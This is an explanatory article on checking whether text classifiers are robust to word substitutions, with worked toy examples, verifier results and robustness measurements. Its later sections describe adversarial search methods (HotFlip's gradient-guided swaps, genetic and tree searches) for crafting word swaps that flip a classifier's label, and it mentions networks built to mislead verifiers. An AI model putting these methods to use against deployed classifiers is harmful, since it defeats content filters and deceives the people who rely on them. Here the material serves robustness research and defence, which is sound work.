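# Local robustness of text classifiers to word substitution and deletion

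## What a local robustness check asks of a text classifier

A text classifier is a model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. It is locally robust at a particular text if its label stays the same under every small change to that text, with "small" defined in advance. A local robustness check is an attempt either to find an altered version that receives a different label or to prove that none exists.

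Changing a single word can flip a classifier's label. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on IMDB film reviews. The network correctly labelled a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found". The altered review is a counterexample to the network's robustness. Much of the literature calls such a counterexample an adversarial example.

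### From images to text

The idea came from image classification. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made networks misclassify images with changes so small that a viewer would hardly notice them. They searched for the changes that most increased the network's error, and the same change could also make a second network, trained on different data, misclassify the image. Other researchers then tried to prove that no such change exists for a given input. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this for small networks meant to keep aircraft from colliding.

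Text had a small research tradition of its own. Jia and colleagues point to work from 2004 and 2006 on spam filters, which real spammers try to get past by rewording their messages. But most researchers on text now use a definition derived from the one for images. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) describe and criticise this borrowing in *The King is Naked*.

The idea is hard to borrow from work on images because text is discrete. As Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) note in *NLP Verification*, any small change to an image's pixels gives another image, whereas there is nothing halfway between "found" and "discovered". Researchers have therefore worked either with regions of the continuous space in which vectors represent words, or with finite sets of real texts made by changing words.

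### A toy classifier

A neural network computes with numbers, so a text classifier begins by turning each word into a vector, which is a list of real numbers. The map from words to vectors is the word embedding. Jia and colleagues started from vectors of 300 numbers each. A toy classifier with seven words and two numbers per word is small enough to work through by hand:

| Word | Vector | Sum of coordinates |
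|---|---|---|
| the, was, movie | (0, 0) | 0 |
| film | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.2 |
| good | (1, 1) | 2 |
| nice | (2, 0.2) | 2.2 |
| fine | (0.2, 1.2) | 1.4 |

The score of a text is the sum of all coordinates of all its words, minus 1. The classifier labels a review positive if its score is above zero and negative otherwise. "The movie was good" scores 0 + 0 + 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, so the classifier labels it positive. Subtracting 1 means that a review needs some praise to count as positive.

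The toy classifier leaves out most of what makes real classifiers hard to analyse. Each word adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of the other words, so the table shows the effect of any replacement. In a real network, the effect of one word depends on the others, and two changes that are harmless separately may flip the label together.

### The formal statement

Let x be the text, f(x) the label that the classifier gives it, and N(x) the neighbourhood of x, meaning the set of altered inputs over which the decision has to stay the same. The classifier is locally robust at x if

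for every x′ in N(x), f(x′) = f(x).

In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) state the property in this general form, for any set of allowed changes. Katz and colleagues use the set of all inputs within a distance δ of x.

Suppose N(x) for the toy classifier contains only "the movie was good" and "the film was good". Their scores are 1 and 0.8, so both labels are positive and the classifier is robust at this text. Enlarging N(x) can make robustness harder to achieve, but never easier. Calling a classifier "robust" therefore means little unless we specify the neighbourhood.

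The condition does not depend on the true label, so a classifier that labels every review positive satisfies it for every text and every neighbourhood, even though it is wrong about every negative review. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) separates consistency of prediction from a stricter requirement, under which the original and all altered inputs must receive the same correct label. For word replacements, *S-GBT* (2026) uses the stricter version, f(x′) = f(x) = y, where y is the true label. This version makes sense only if y is the right label for everything in N(x), and whoever builds the neighbourhood must ensure this.

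Robustness also differs from accuracy on ordinary test data, because test data contain texts as people wrote them, and a counterexample may be a text that nobody has written. One conventionally trained network of Jia and colleagues classified 89% of unaltered reviews correctly, but only 7.9% of a sample of 1,000 after an automated search for word replacements that would cause errors. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* had reported similar failures on images, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) interprets them as a sign that classifiers with excellent test results have not learned the concepts that determine the right label.

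Katz and colleagues list as a main drawback of local robustness that a result for one input need not carry over to inputs that nobody has checked. No useful classifier could be locally robust at every input. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) gives the reason for continuous inputs. A classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary between them, and an input close enough to the boundary always has neighbours on the other side.

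Jia and colleagues linked each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its close neighbours and found that 19,122 of the words formed a single connected group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". If a classifier were robust at every text to replacements along these links, it would have to give the same label at each step of the chain from "excellent" to "terrible", so swapping one of these words for the other could never change the label.

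Definitions of global robustness, which covers all inputs, therefore require something weaker. Katz and colleagues require only that the network's confidence in each label differ by less than a chosen amount between any two nearby inputs. This is harder to check, because neither input is fixed and the calculation needs two copies of the network. In 2017 their program could check the local property on networks of several hundred nodes, but the global one on only a few dozen. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* instead adds an extra label for inputs on which the classifier's decision is not guaranteed to be robust.

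### Proof, counterexample or no answer

The program that performs the check, called a verifier, may find a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the classifier on it. It may instead produce a certificate, which is a proof that N(x) contains no counterexample. If it stops with neither, the check is undecided.

Some checks end undecided because N(x) usually has too many members to try them all. The median IMDB review in the experiments of Jia and colleagues had 10³¹ permitted variants. Verifiers instead calculate a lower bound on the margin across the whole neighbourhood. The margin is the original label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. (In the toy classifier, the score itself can serve as the margin for a text labelled positive.) If the bound is above zero, no altered input can change the label and the proof is complete. If it is below zero, the result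 is inconclusive, because the smallest margin in the neighbourhood may still be above zero. The verifier can then search for a counterexample, or split the problem into smaller cases and calculate a tighter bound for each.

The splitting can take a very long time. Many networks use units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. With n such units, there may be 2ⁿ combinations of cases to examine. Katz and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. In practice, verifiers run under a time limit.

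*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if the property being checked holds whenever the verifier reports that it does, and complete if the verifier reports the property whenever it holds. A search that reports "robust" when it finds no counterexample is complete, because it will find none when none exists, but it is not sound, because it may have missed one. A program that always returns "undecided" is sound but certifies nothing. Most certification methods for text are sound but incomplete, so they issue no false certificates but fail to certify some texts at which the classifier is robust.

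De Palma and colleagues use "complete" more strictly, for a verifier that always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. They add that verifiers that are complete in theory lose this property under time limits. Casadio and colleagues describe methods based on random sampling as not strictly sound, because these methods can issue a wrong certificate with a small probability, typically 0.01%.

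The annual competition for verifiers shows how often these outcomes occur on a real but small text problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,080 checks of two networks. One recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. Each neighbourhood was a box in a space of sentence vectors, just large enough to hold a sentence and a set of automatically generated variants. Each check had a time limit of 20 seconds. The two best tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, decided every check, with 418 certificates and 662 counterexamples. PyRAT, in third place, left 33 undecided.

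A correct answer earned 10 points, an undecided check earned none, and an incorrect answer lost 150. NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers but finished this benchmark with −3,270 points because 86 of its other answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The leading tools answered every check correctly, in large part because the networks were small, with a single hidden layer of 128 units. A counterexample in this benchmark is a vector inside a box, which need not be the vector of any sentence.

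Even a sound verifier's certificate may not hold for the network in use. Szász and colleagues point out that the proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the precision and the order of the operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, calculated from left to right, gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. They built networks whose behaviour changes with these differences, and the networks misled every verifier they tested. The attack requires deliberate tampering with the network, so it does not show that ordinary certificates are often wrong.

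### Accuracy under alteration

Each check covers one text, so researchers summarise a classifier's robustness by running checks on a whole test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test texts for which it labels every text in the neighbourhood correctly. Researchers want to know robust accuracy, but they can rarely compute it exactly for neighbourhoods of realistic size. Jia and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on it instead.

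The upper bound on robust accuracy is accuracy under attack, the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which a search finds no counterexample. Robust accuracy may be lower than this because the search may miss some counterexamples. The lower bound is certified accuracy, the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which there is a certificate. Some correctly labelled texts without a certificate may also be robust, since the proof can fail even when no counterexample exists.

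In a hypothetical test, a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly. A search finds counterexamples for 30 of the 90, a sound verifier certifies another 45, and 15 remain undecided. Clean accuracy is 90%, accuracy under attack is 60%, and certified accuracy is 45%. Robust accuracy is therefore at least 45% and at most 60%. A better search could lower the upper bound, and a better verifier could raise the lower bound, without any change to the classifier.

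Comparing classifiers by certified accuracy alone can be misleading when some checks run out of time. Ladner and colleagues give figures for two networks that classify small photographs, tested against slight changes to every pixel with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. One had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, and 6.58% of its checks ran out of time, so its robust accuracy is at most 72.62%. A wider version of the same network had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, but 14.33% of its checks ran out of time, so its robust accuracy is at most 74.61%. The wider network may therefore be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

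## Checking a region around the text in embedding space

A network computes with vectors, so the neighbourhood that carries over most directly from images is a region around the vectors of the text. Placed end to end, the vectors of all the words in a text form one long vector x. A text of 100 words with 50 numbers per word gives a vector of 5,000 numbers. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska define local continuous robustness at x as robustness over the neighbourhood of all vectors x′ with

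‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two vectors and ε is a small number chosen in advance. This neighbourhood is the ball of radius ε around x. It contains infinitely many vectors, and almost none of them corresponds to a text, because a vocabulary has only finitely many words.

### Which distance, and which words may move

Most checks use one of two distances. Euclidean distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate differences. The maximum norm is the largest difference in any single coordinate, so its "ball" is a cube that extends ε in both directions along every coordinate.

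The choice of norm matters when several words change at once. Catellier, Vaiter and Garreau (2023), in *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers*, prove that replacing k words moves the long vector by a Euclidean distance of at most √k times the largest distance between any two words. A Euclidean ball therefore needs twice the radius to guarantee covering four swaps instead of one. In the maximum norm, only the word that moves furthest counts, so the same radius covers any number of swaps.

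La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, let the vectors at chosen word positions move and fix all the others. On news texts, using one five-dimensional embedding, they certified an average Euclidean radius of 0.072 when one word could move, 0.029 for two and 0.025 for three.

### The toy classifier inside a ball

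The toy classifier gives "the movie was good" a score of 1, and the vector of "good" is (1, 1). Suppose that only "good" may move, and measure distance in the maximum norm. Each of its two coordinates can then fall by at most ε, so the lowest score in the region is

(1 − ε) + (1 − ε) − 1 = 1 − 2ε.

This is above zero whenever ε is below 0.5, so the classifier is provably robust for every such radius. The nearest other word, "fine" at (0.2, 1.2), differs from "good" by 0.8 in the first coordinate, so the certificate is true but covers no word except "good".

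A radius of 0.8 brings "fine" into the region, but the lowest score is now 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, at the vector (0.2, 0.2), which doesn't correspond to any word. "The movie was fine" scores 0.4, so the classifier labels both real texts in the region positive, but the check still fails. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's main objection to continuous robustness is that a vector that matches no word can block the proof for a region in which every real word is harmless. They also show that robustness on the whole ball guarantees robustness for every real text inside it, but that the reverse does not hold.

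With Euclidean distance, the lowest score in the region is 1 − √2·ε, which is positive only up to a radius of about 0.71. The word "fine" lies at a distance of about 0.82, so a region large enough to include it still fails the check.

Some certificates do cover other texts. If all four words may move by up to ε in the maximum norm, eight coordinates can fall together and the lowest score is 1 − 8ε. At ε = 0.1 this is 0.2, so the proof succeeds. "Film" is exactly 0.1 away from "movie", so the certificate covers "the film was good". It covers 64 texts in total, because "the", "was", "movie" and "film" can each stand in any of the first three positions. Most are gibberish, such as "film was the good", and none replaces "good" with a synonym.

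### The maximal safe radius

One can also compute how large ε can be before the label changes, rather than checking a single fixed ε. La Malfa and colleagues call this the maximal safe radius, which is the distance from the text to the nearest vector with a different label. In the toy example, the radius is 0.5 when only the vector for "good" moves.

Computing this number exactly is NP-hard for neural networks. Knowing it would settle a local robustness check at any radius, since one could simply compare it with the radius, so computing it is at least as hard as those checks, which are NP-complete. The difficulty comes from the number of cases to examine. As Casadio and colleagues describe, each case is easy on its own because it leaves only linear conditions, which linear programming can solve.

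La Malfa and colleagues therefore compute a lower and an upper limit for the radius. The lower limit comes from linear relaxation, which bounds each curved or bent function in the network between two straight lines. For example, if a unit turns negative inputs into zero and its input z is between −1 and 3, its output lies between the lines z and 0.75(z + 1). Passing such lines through all the layers gives a linear function that never exceeds the network's true margin in the region. The minimum of a linear function over a ball is easy to calculate, and if that minimum is positive, the ball is safe. The largest radius that passes this test is a guaranteed lower limit. The existing tool CNN-Cert does this for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters along the text, and POPQORN does it for recurrent networks, which read the words in order.

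A tree search looks for word substitutions that change the label. The distance to any one of them is an upper limit on the radius of the safe ball, which cannot contain such a substitution. In an illustration from the paper, the certified ball around "strange" contains "odd", so that replacement is safe. "Timeless" lies outside the certified ball but closer than the nearest known label-changing word, so it is unknown whether that replacement would change the label.

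The two limits may never be equal, even with a perfect search. In the toy example, the nearest words that change the label when they replace "good" are "the", "was" and "movie", all at distance 1. The true safe radius is 0.5, the distance to the nearest vector that changes the label. That vector is not a word, so a search over words alone cannot find it.

### Measured radii

La Malfa and colleagues trained more than 20 plain convolutional and recurrent networks on four collections of text: IMDB film reviews, single sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST), and two sets of news items, AG News and NEWS. They used two kinds of embedding. GloVe vectors are based on how often words occur near each other in a large body of text. The network learns the other kind along with the classification task, and these vectors mainly record whether a word is positive or negative.

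Safe radii were much smaller for longer word vectors. The table gives results for the learned embeddings when one word's vector changes. The radius is the average certified lower limit, given as a share of the diameter, which is the greatest possible distance between two word vectors. The IMDB shares are the published radii divided by the diameter.

| Numbers per word | SST accuracy | SST radius | IMDB accuracy | IMDB radius |
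|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.0% | 0.278 | 78.9% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 75.6% | 0.141 | 78.8% | 0.67 |
| 25 | 75.7% | 0.023 | 78.0% | 0.25 |
| 50 | 81.1% | 0.004 | 78.0% | 0.06 |
| 100 | 81.8% | 0.002 | 77.8% | 0.03 |

The toy formula suggests a reason. The 2 in 1 − 2ε is the number of coordinates that can fall together. With 100 coordinates of equal weight, the formula would be 1 − 100ε, so many tiny changes would add up to a large one. Short vectors did not reduce accuracy on IMDB, but they did on SST and AG News. On AG News, which has four labels, the network was right 41% of the time with five numbers per word, against 78% with 100.

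The limits were often far apart. For one SST network with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, the average lower limit was 0.007 of the diameter and the average upper limit was 0.646. Part of the gap arises because the upper limit was set to the full diameter wherever the search found no label-changing word. A high average upper limit may therefore mean that label-changing words are far away or that the search missed them.

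Some IMDB reviews had a certified radius larger than the largest distance between any two words in the vocabulary. The ball around the moving word then contains the entire vocabulary, so the mismatch between vectors and words does no harm. No single-word swap can change the label, whether the new word is a synonym, an antonym or nonsense. The same holds for the toy classifier on the three-word review "good nice nice", which scores 5.4. The largest coordinate difference between any two words in its vocabulary is 2.1, so moving one word that far lowers the score by at most 4.2 and leaves it at 1.2 or higher.

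The example also fits two patterns in the experiments. Networks trained on long texts were more robust than those trained on short ones, and the classification was harder to change when several words in a text pointed to the same label. Recurrent networks were less robust to changes in the first few words, which influence every later step, while convolutional networks did not show this weakness.

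The meaning of a given radius also depends on the embedding. "Good" and "bad" often occur in the same contexts, so their GloVe vectors may be close together. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that distance alone is a poor guide to meaning for such vectors, especially high-dimensional ones. They also tried counter-fitting, which adjusts an embedding to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. On AG News, it doubled the average certified radius for five-dimensional learned vectors, from 0.072 to 0.145, but barely changed it for 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, from 0.040 to 0.043.

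### Shaping the region around real sentences

Ideally, a single radius in the embedding would take in all harmless changes and leave out all harmful ones. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes testing this with a declared list of edits that keep the meaning and another of edits that change it. The test subtracts the largest squared distance in the first list from the smallest in the second, and a positive result means that some radius separates the two lists. For the toy word "good", the furthest synonym is "nice", at a squared Euclidean distance of 1.64, and the nearest word that expresses no praise is at 2, so the difference is 0.36. In the maximum norm, "nice" and "movie" are both at distance 1, so no radius separates them. Even the Euclidean ball that just reaches "nice" fails the robustness check, because the lowest score inside it is about −0.8.

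Packing the embedding vectors more tightly does not necessarily help. According to *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), a training setting that contracted a language model's embedding space also reduced the radius that a verifier could certify. The distances between related words hardly changed, so some related words fell outside the certified region.

Casadio and colleagues change the shape of the region instead. They use boxes like those in the verifier competition, each running from the lowest to the highest value in each coordinate among the vectors of a sentence and its altered versions. Each box is therefore wide in coordinates where these vectors differ and narrow in the others. In the toy example, the box around "good" and "fine" runs from 0.2 to 1 in the first coordinate and from 1 to 1.2 in the second. Its lowest score is 0.2 + 1 − 1 = 0.2, so a certificate exists and covers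 "fine", whereas the cube of radius 0.8 that also contains "fine" has a lowest score of −0.6.

The convex hull, the region a rubber sheet stretched around the points would enclose, would fit more tightly than a box. With the 30 coordinates used in these experiments, the computation needed to construct it grows with the 15th power of the number of points. Casadio and colleagues use boxes but first rotate the coordinates to align with the directions in which the sentences vary most, which makes the boxes smaller.

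Their classifiers perform the competition's two tasks, recognising robot questions (such as "Are you a robot?") and medical questions. A separate language model computes the sentence vectors. For each kind of region, they measured the share of regions that a verifier could certify and the share of altered sentences whose vectors fell inside some region, which they call generalisability. There were 144,500 altered sentences for the robot questions and 11,209 for the medical ones. The alterations were typing errors, dropped or repeated words, changed word order and, for medical questions, rewritings by a language model called Polyjuice.

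| Task | Region | Regions certified | Altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Robot questions | Cube, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions | Box around word-level changes | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Medical questions | Cube, ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical questions | Cube, ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Medical questions | Box around rewritten sentences | 50.09% | 28.74% |

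Nearly all of the smallest cubes could be certified, but most of them contained no altered sentences. For the medical questions, they held only 10 of the 11,209 altered sentences. Choosing a cube size only by the share of certificates would therefore favor these cubes, which show almost nothing about how the classifier treats other sentences.

The boxes did better than cubes of similar volume, so their shape mattered as well as their size. The certified shares in the table come from ERAN, an incomplete verifier. Marabou, which splits the problem into cases, certified 11.69% of the boxes for robot questions and 61.57% of those for medical questions. Training the medical classifier against the worst vectors inside its boxes raised Marabou's share for medical questions to 82.24%, and the verifier α,β-CROWN certified 88.41% of the boxes for the same network. Adding altered sentences to the training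 data instead lowered Marabou's share to 38.22%.

All 3,400 boxes for robot questions together fill about 6 × 10⁻²³ percent of the space spanned by the training sentences, yet they contain nearly half of the altered sentences. The original network had no certificate for the large majority of these boxes, but the "nearly half" figure counts sentences in all of them. Some of the altered sentences were also produced by the same kinds of change used to build the boxes, so a question in quite different words may be less likely to fall inside one.

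A box that encloses more sentences may also include some that deserve a different label. Casadio and colleagues start from "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", which the language model Vicuna rephrased as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The new sentence no longer asks whether the other party is human. If its vector lies in a certified box, the classifier is guaranteed to mislabel it. They call this an embedding error and propose reporting the share of boxes that contain at least one sentence from another class.

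Such errors can start with the altered sentences. Two people judged 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. For robot questions altered by simple rules, they confirmed the original label in 88% and 85% of cases, but for Vicuna's rephrasings in only 78% and 70%. They often disagreed about which sentences had kept their label, so the true error rate is uncertain. An exact proof does not correct these errors, because they come from the choice of region.

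*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the boxes of Casadio and colleagues can also describe regions defined for the whole input space, not just regions around a particular text.

### Finding the words that settle a decision

The same check can help explain a decision, because the user chooses which words' vectors may vary. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) look for the smallest set of words that, when held fixed, keeps the label unchanged however the vectors of the other words vary within their regions. Such a set always exists, because fixing the whole text leaves nothing to vary.

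Balls of equal size around every word give poor explanations. In the toy example with ε = 0.2 in the maximum norm, fixing one word leaves six coordinates free, and the lowest score is −0.2. Fixing two words raises the lowest score to 0.2. Any two words are enough, so "the" and "was" explain the positive label as well as "good" does. With real networks, the explanation can grow too long to be useful. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the explanation was already the entire review at ε = 0.1.

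The experiments therefore mostly use the smallest box around the k words nearest to each word. The toy example uses Euclidean distance and k = 4, counting the word itself. The boxes around "the", "movie" and "was" are small and also reach "film", and moving all three words within them can lower the score by at most 0.6. The box around "good" includes "fine", "nice" and one of the words at (0, 0), so moving "good" can lower the score by 2. The explanation is "good", because fixing it alone keeps the score at 0.4 or higher, and fixing any other single word is not enough.

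One of the paper's two algorithms finds such sets by collecting counterexamples. If changing only "good" flips the label, every valid explanation must include "good". More generally, an explanation must include at least one of the words changed in each known counterexample. The algorithm takes the smallest set that meets this condition and uses a verifier to check whether fixing those words keeps the label unchanged. If the verifier returns a new counterexample, the algorithm adds it to the collection and repeats the process. The other algorithm searches for the largest set of words that can all vary without changing the label, and the remaining words form the explanation.

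Both algorithms need many checks, so the paper uses small networks with at most about 20,000 parameters and texts of at most 100 words. Neither algorithm was always faster. With balls of radius 0.05, the first took about 9 seconds on "insanely hilarious!" and the second took 48. On "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected", the first took about 10 seconds and the second less than half a second.

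The paper compares its results with Anchors, a popular method that looks for words that, when kept fixed, leave the label unchanged in nearly all randomly altered texts. For a fully connected network on SST, the label stayed the same in 99.6% of the random alterations on average, but only 12.5% of the word sets found by Anchors guaranteed the label throughout the boxes. For a convolutional network, none of the word sets guaranteed it. These figures measure different things, because Anchors was not designed to give such guarantees and tests only real replacement words, while a box also contains vectors that belong to no word. Some of the failures may therefore be ones that no text could cause.

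The same reservation applies to the paper's test for bias. A user chooses words that should not affect the decision, such as a director's name, and the verifier holds every other word fixed. If some vector in the boxes around the chosen words changes the label, the paper calls the decision biased. It reports such a result for a review that mentions Salma Hayek and Julie Taymor, with boxes around the 375 nearest neighbours of each word. To show that another name would have changed the label, one would still have to find that name and run the classifier on the new text.

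## Checking the texts reachable by replacing words

The second kind of neighbourhood contains only real texts, so any counterexample is something a person could type. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska call robustness over such a neighbourhood local discrete robustness. They start from the ball of radius ε around the embedded text and keep only the points at which every vector is the embedding of a word. The classifier is robust in this sense if it gives all the remaining texts the same label as the original.

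Continuous robustness implies discrete robustness at the same radius, because every text in the discrete neighbourhood is also a point in the ball. The converse is false. In the toy example, the classifier fails the continuous check on the Euclidean ball around "good" that just reaches "nice". But the only words in that ball are "good", "fine" and "nice", and the classifier labels "the movie was ..." positive with any of them at the end.

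Now let "movie" change to "film" as well. This gives six texts, with the following scores:

| | good | nice | fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| the movie was … | 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| the film was … | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

All six scores are positive, and running the classifier on the six texts is a complete proof of robustness to these replacements. A ball in the maximum norm needs a radius of 1 to contain these texts. If the vectors of "movie" and "good" can both move that far, the lowest score is 1 − 4 = −3, so the check on the ball fails.

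Vectors that match no word are only part of the cause. The ball of radius 1 around "good" also contains "movie", and "the movie was movie" scores −1, so even the discrete property fails at this radius. A list of permitted replacements avoids the problem because it can include "nice" and leave out "movie", although both are equally far from "good".

### Building the substitution sets

Most research on word replacement uses lists of allowed substitutes. For each position i in the text x, the substitution set S(x, i) contains the original word and its allowed substitutes. The neighbourhood consists of every text formed by choosing one word from each set and keeping the positions in order.

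Jia and colleagues adapted their sets from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018). They take the eight nearest neighbours of a word among counter-fitted vectors and discard any that are too far away. They then use a language model, which estimates how probable a text is, to reject replacements that make the text much less probable. The classifier uses different vectors, so two words that are close together in the counter-fitted vectors can be far apart in the classifier's.

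The original method recalculated the lists after every change, so one replacement could change which others were allowed, and repeated replacements could move a word away from its original meaning. Jia and colleagues fixed the lists in advance from the original text and let each word change only once. The neighbourhood is then clearly defined, which is necessary for a proof.

Other lists come from reference works. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), Huang, Stanforth and colleagues use PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and keep only replacements with the same part of speech. Some attacks use WordNet, which groups English words by sense, and others use the language model BERT to predict words for a blank in the sentence. Nearest neighbours are still commonly used. Both *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution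 Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* define a substitution set as the k nearest words within a chosen Euclidean distance.

Giving all neighbouring words the same vector would make the check unnecessary, because no swap could then change the classifier's decision. Jia and colleagues rejected this because it would turn the group of 19,122 linked words described earlier, which includes "excellent" and "terrible", into one word. Of the other 30,878 words in the vocabulary, 24,389 have no neighbours, so merging would not affect them. A substitution set extends only one link from the original word, so a single check does not cover a whole chain of neighbours.

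### Budgets and the number of texts

The number of texts in the neighbourhood is the product of the sizes of the substitution sets. Jia and colleagues let every word change at once, so the median IMDB review has 10³¹ variants and the maximum is 10²⁷¹. Huang and colleagues set a budget, letting at most δ words change at once.

A budget makes the neighbourhood much smaller. A text of 100 words with four alternatives for each has about 8 × 10⁶⁹ variants without a budget. With a budget of two words it has 79,601, counting the original, and with three words about 10.4 million. In the SST test set, with PPDB synonyms, the largest neighbourhood has 49 texts for a budget of one word, 674 for two and 5,136 for three. A budget also weakens the result, since a certificate for three changes does not cover a fourth.

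Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, work out what the budget does to the difficulty of the problem. They distinguish four tasks and give their complexity for networks in general:

| Task | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Find a counterexample | in NP: a proposed answer is quick to check |
| Find the counterexample with the fewest changes | NP-hard |
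| Prove that there is no counterexample | in coNP: a counterexample is a quick disproof |
| Count the counterexamples | #P-hard, at least as hard as any problem in NP |

For a fixed budget of δ word replacements, a program can prove robustness in polynomial time by checking every variant of the text, which is possible only because language is discrete. If the text has n words and the largest substitution set has v, the number of variants grows no faster than (nv)^δ.

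A polynomial-time check can still take a long time, because the budget is the exponent. Yang and colleagues certified a BERT classifier with 110 million parameters by running it on every variant, with up to five synonyms for each word. For IMDB reviews, a successful proof took an average of 3 seconds with a budget of one word, 247 seconds with two, and 6,448 seconds (nearly two hours) with three. They report no IMDB results for four.

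The table gives the share of sampled texts certified for BERT. MR is a collection of single sentences from film reviews. In SNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Only the second sentence may change.

| Texts | Average length | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 215 words | 87.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% | not reported |
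| MR | 20 words | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| SNLI | 8 words | 28.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

Predictions on the longest texts are the most robust to a fixed number of word changes, as expected, since three words are a small part of a long review but over a third of an eight-word sentence. The results are exact, in that every text without a certificate has a known counterexample. The method does not use the network's internals.

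Yang and colleagues also define a maximum robustness radius, the largest number of word replacements for which a text has no counterexample. This is the discrete counterpart of the maximal safe radius. Enumeration gives a lower bound on the radius, and a counterexample with k changes shows that the radius is below k.

### Searching for a counterexample

When there are too many variants to try them all, a search can test only some of them. The worst text for the toy classifier is easy to find because it contains the word with the lowest sum at each position, here "film" and "fine". In a real network, combining the most damaging single changes may not produce the most damaging combination.

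#### Following the gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the network's own derivatives to choose replacements. The loss is a number that rises as the network becomes less confident in the correct label. Its gradient g at one position gives the rate at which the loss changes as each coordinate of that word's vector changes. Replacing word a with word b therefore changes the loss by roughly

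g · (v_b − v_a),

where v_a and v_b are the two vectors. One pass forward through the network and one pass back give g at every position, and with it an estimate for every possible swap.

If the loss is the negative of the toy score, the gradient g is (−1, −1) at every position. Replacing "good" with "fine" changes the vector by (−0.8, 0.2), so the estimated rise in loss is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This estimate exactly matches the fall in the score because the toy classifier is linear. In a real network, the estimate can be inaccurate because the gradient only describes how the loss changes near the current vector, and another word's vector may be far away.

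To make several changes, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the b most promising altered texts at each step and extends each by one more change. Making up to r changes takes about b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Calculating the exact loss of every possible change would multiply the number of passes by the length of the text and the size of the vocabulary.

HotFlip mainly attacked classifiers that read text character by character, and it fooled a conventionally trained one on 98% of AG News texts. At word level, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with similar vectors and the same part of speech, and did not replace function words. With one or two replacements, they found just 41 counterexamples in SST, 2% of the sentences the network classified correctly. In some, a stronger word of praise replaced a milder one in a negative review, such as "terrific"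 in place of "good".

#### Breeding altered texts

The genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues uses only the classifier's outputs. It starts with 60 copies of the review and replaces one word in each. It picks the word at random, favouring words with many neighbours, then chooses the permitted replacement that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

If the best copy now receives the wrong label, the search ends. Otherwise, the best copy passes unchanged into the next generation, and the search creates 59 new ones. For each new copy, it draws two parents, and texts closer to the wrong label are more likely to be drawn. It takes each word of the child at random from one parent or the other, then replaces one more word. The search fails after 20 generations or when it would have to change more than 20% of the words.

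On 1,000 IMDB reviews that a recurrent network had classified correctly, this genetic search succeeded 97% of the time and changed an average of 14.7% of the words. Making replacements one after another, without a population, succeeded 52% of the time. The network reclassified one negative review as positive after "horrific" and "horrifying" replaced "terrible", "regarded" replaced "considered" and "youngsters" replaced "kids". The method is still in use. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes a genetic search that is also designed to keep the number of replaced words low.

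#### Searching a tree

The tree search of La Malfa and colleagues, which supplied the upper limits on the safe radius, decides which positions to change. The first level of the tree has one branch for each word in the text, the second level adds another word, and so on. At each step the search expands the branch with the highest value of

Q/N + α√(2 ln N′ / N).

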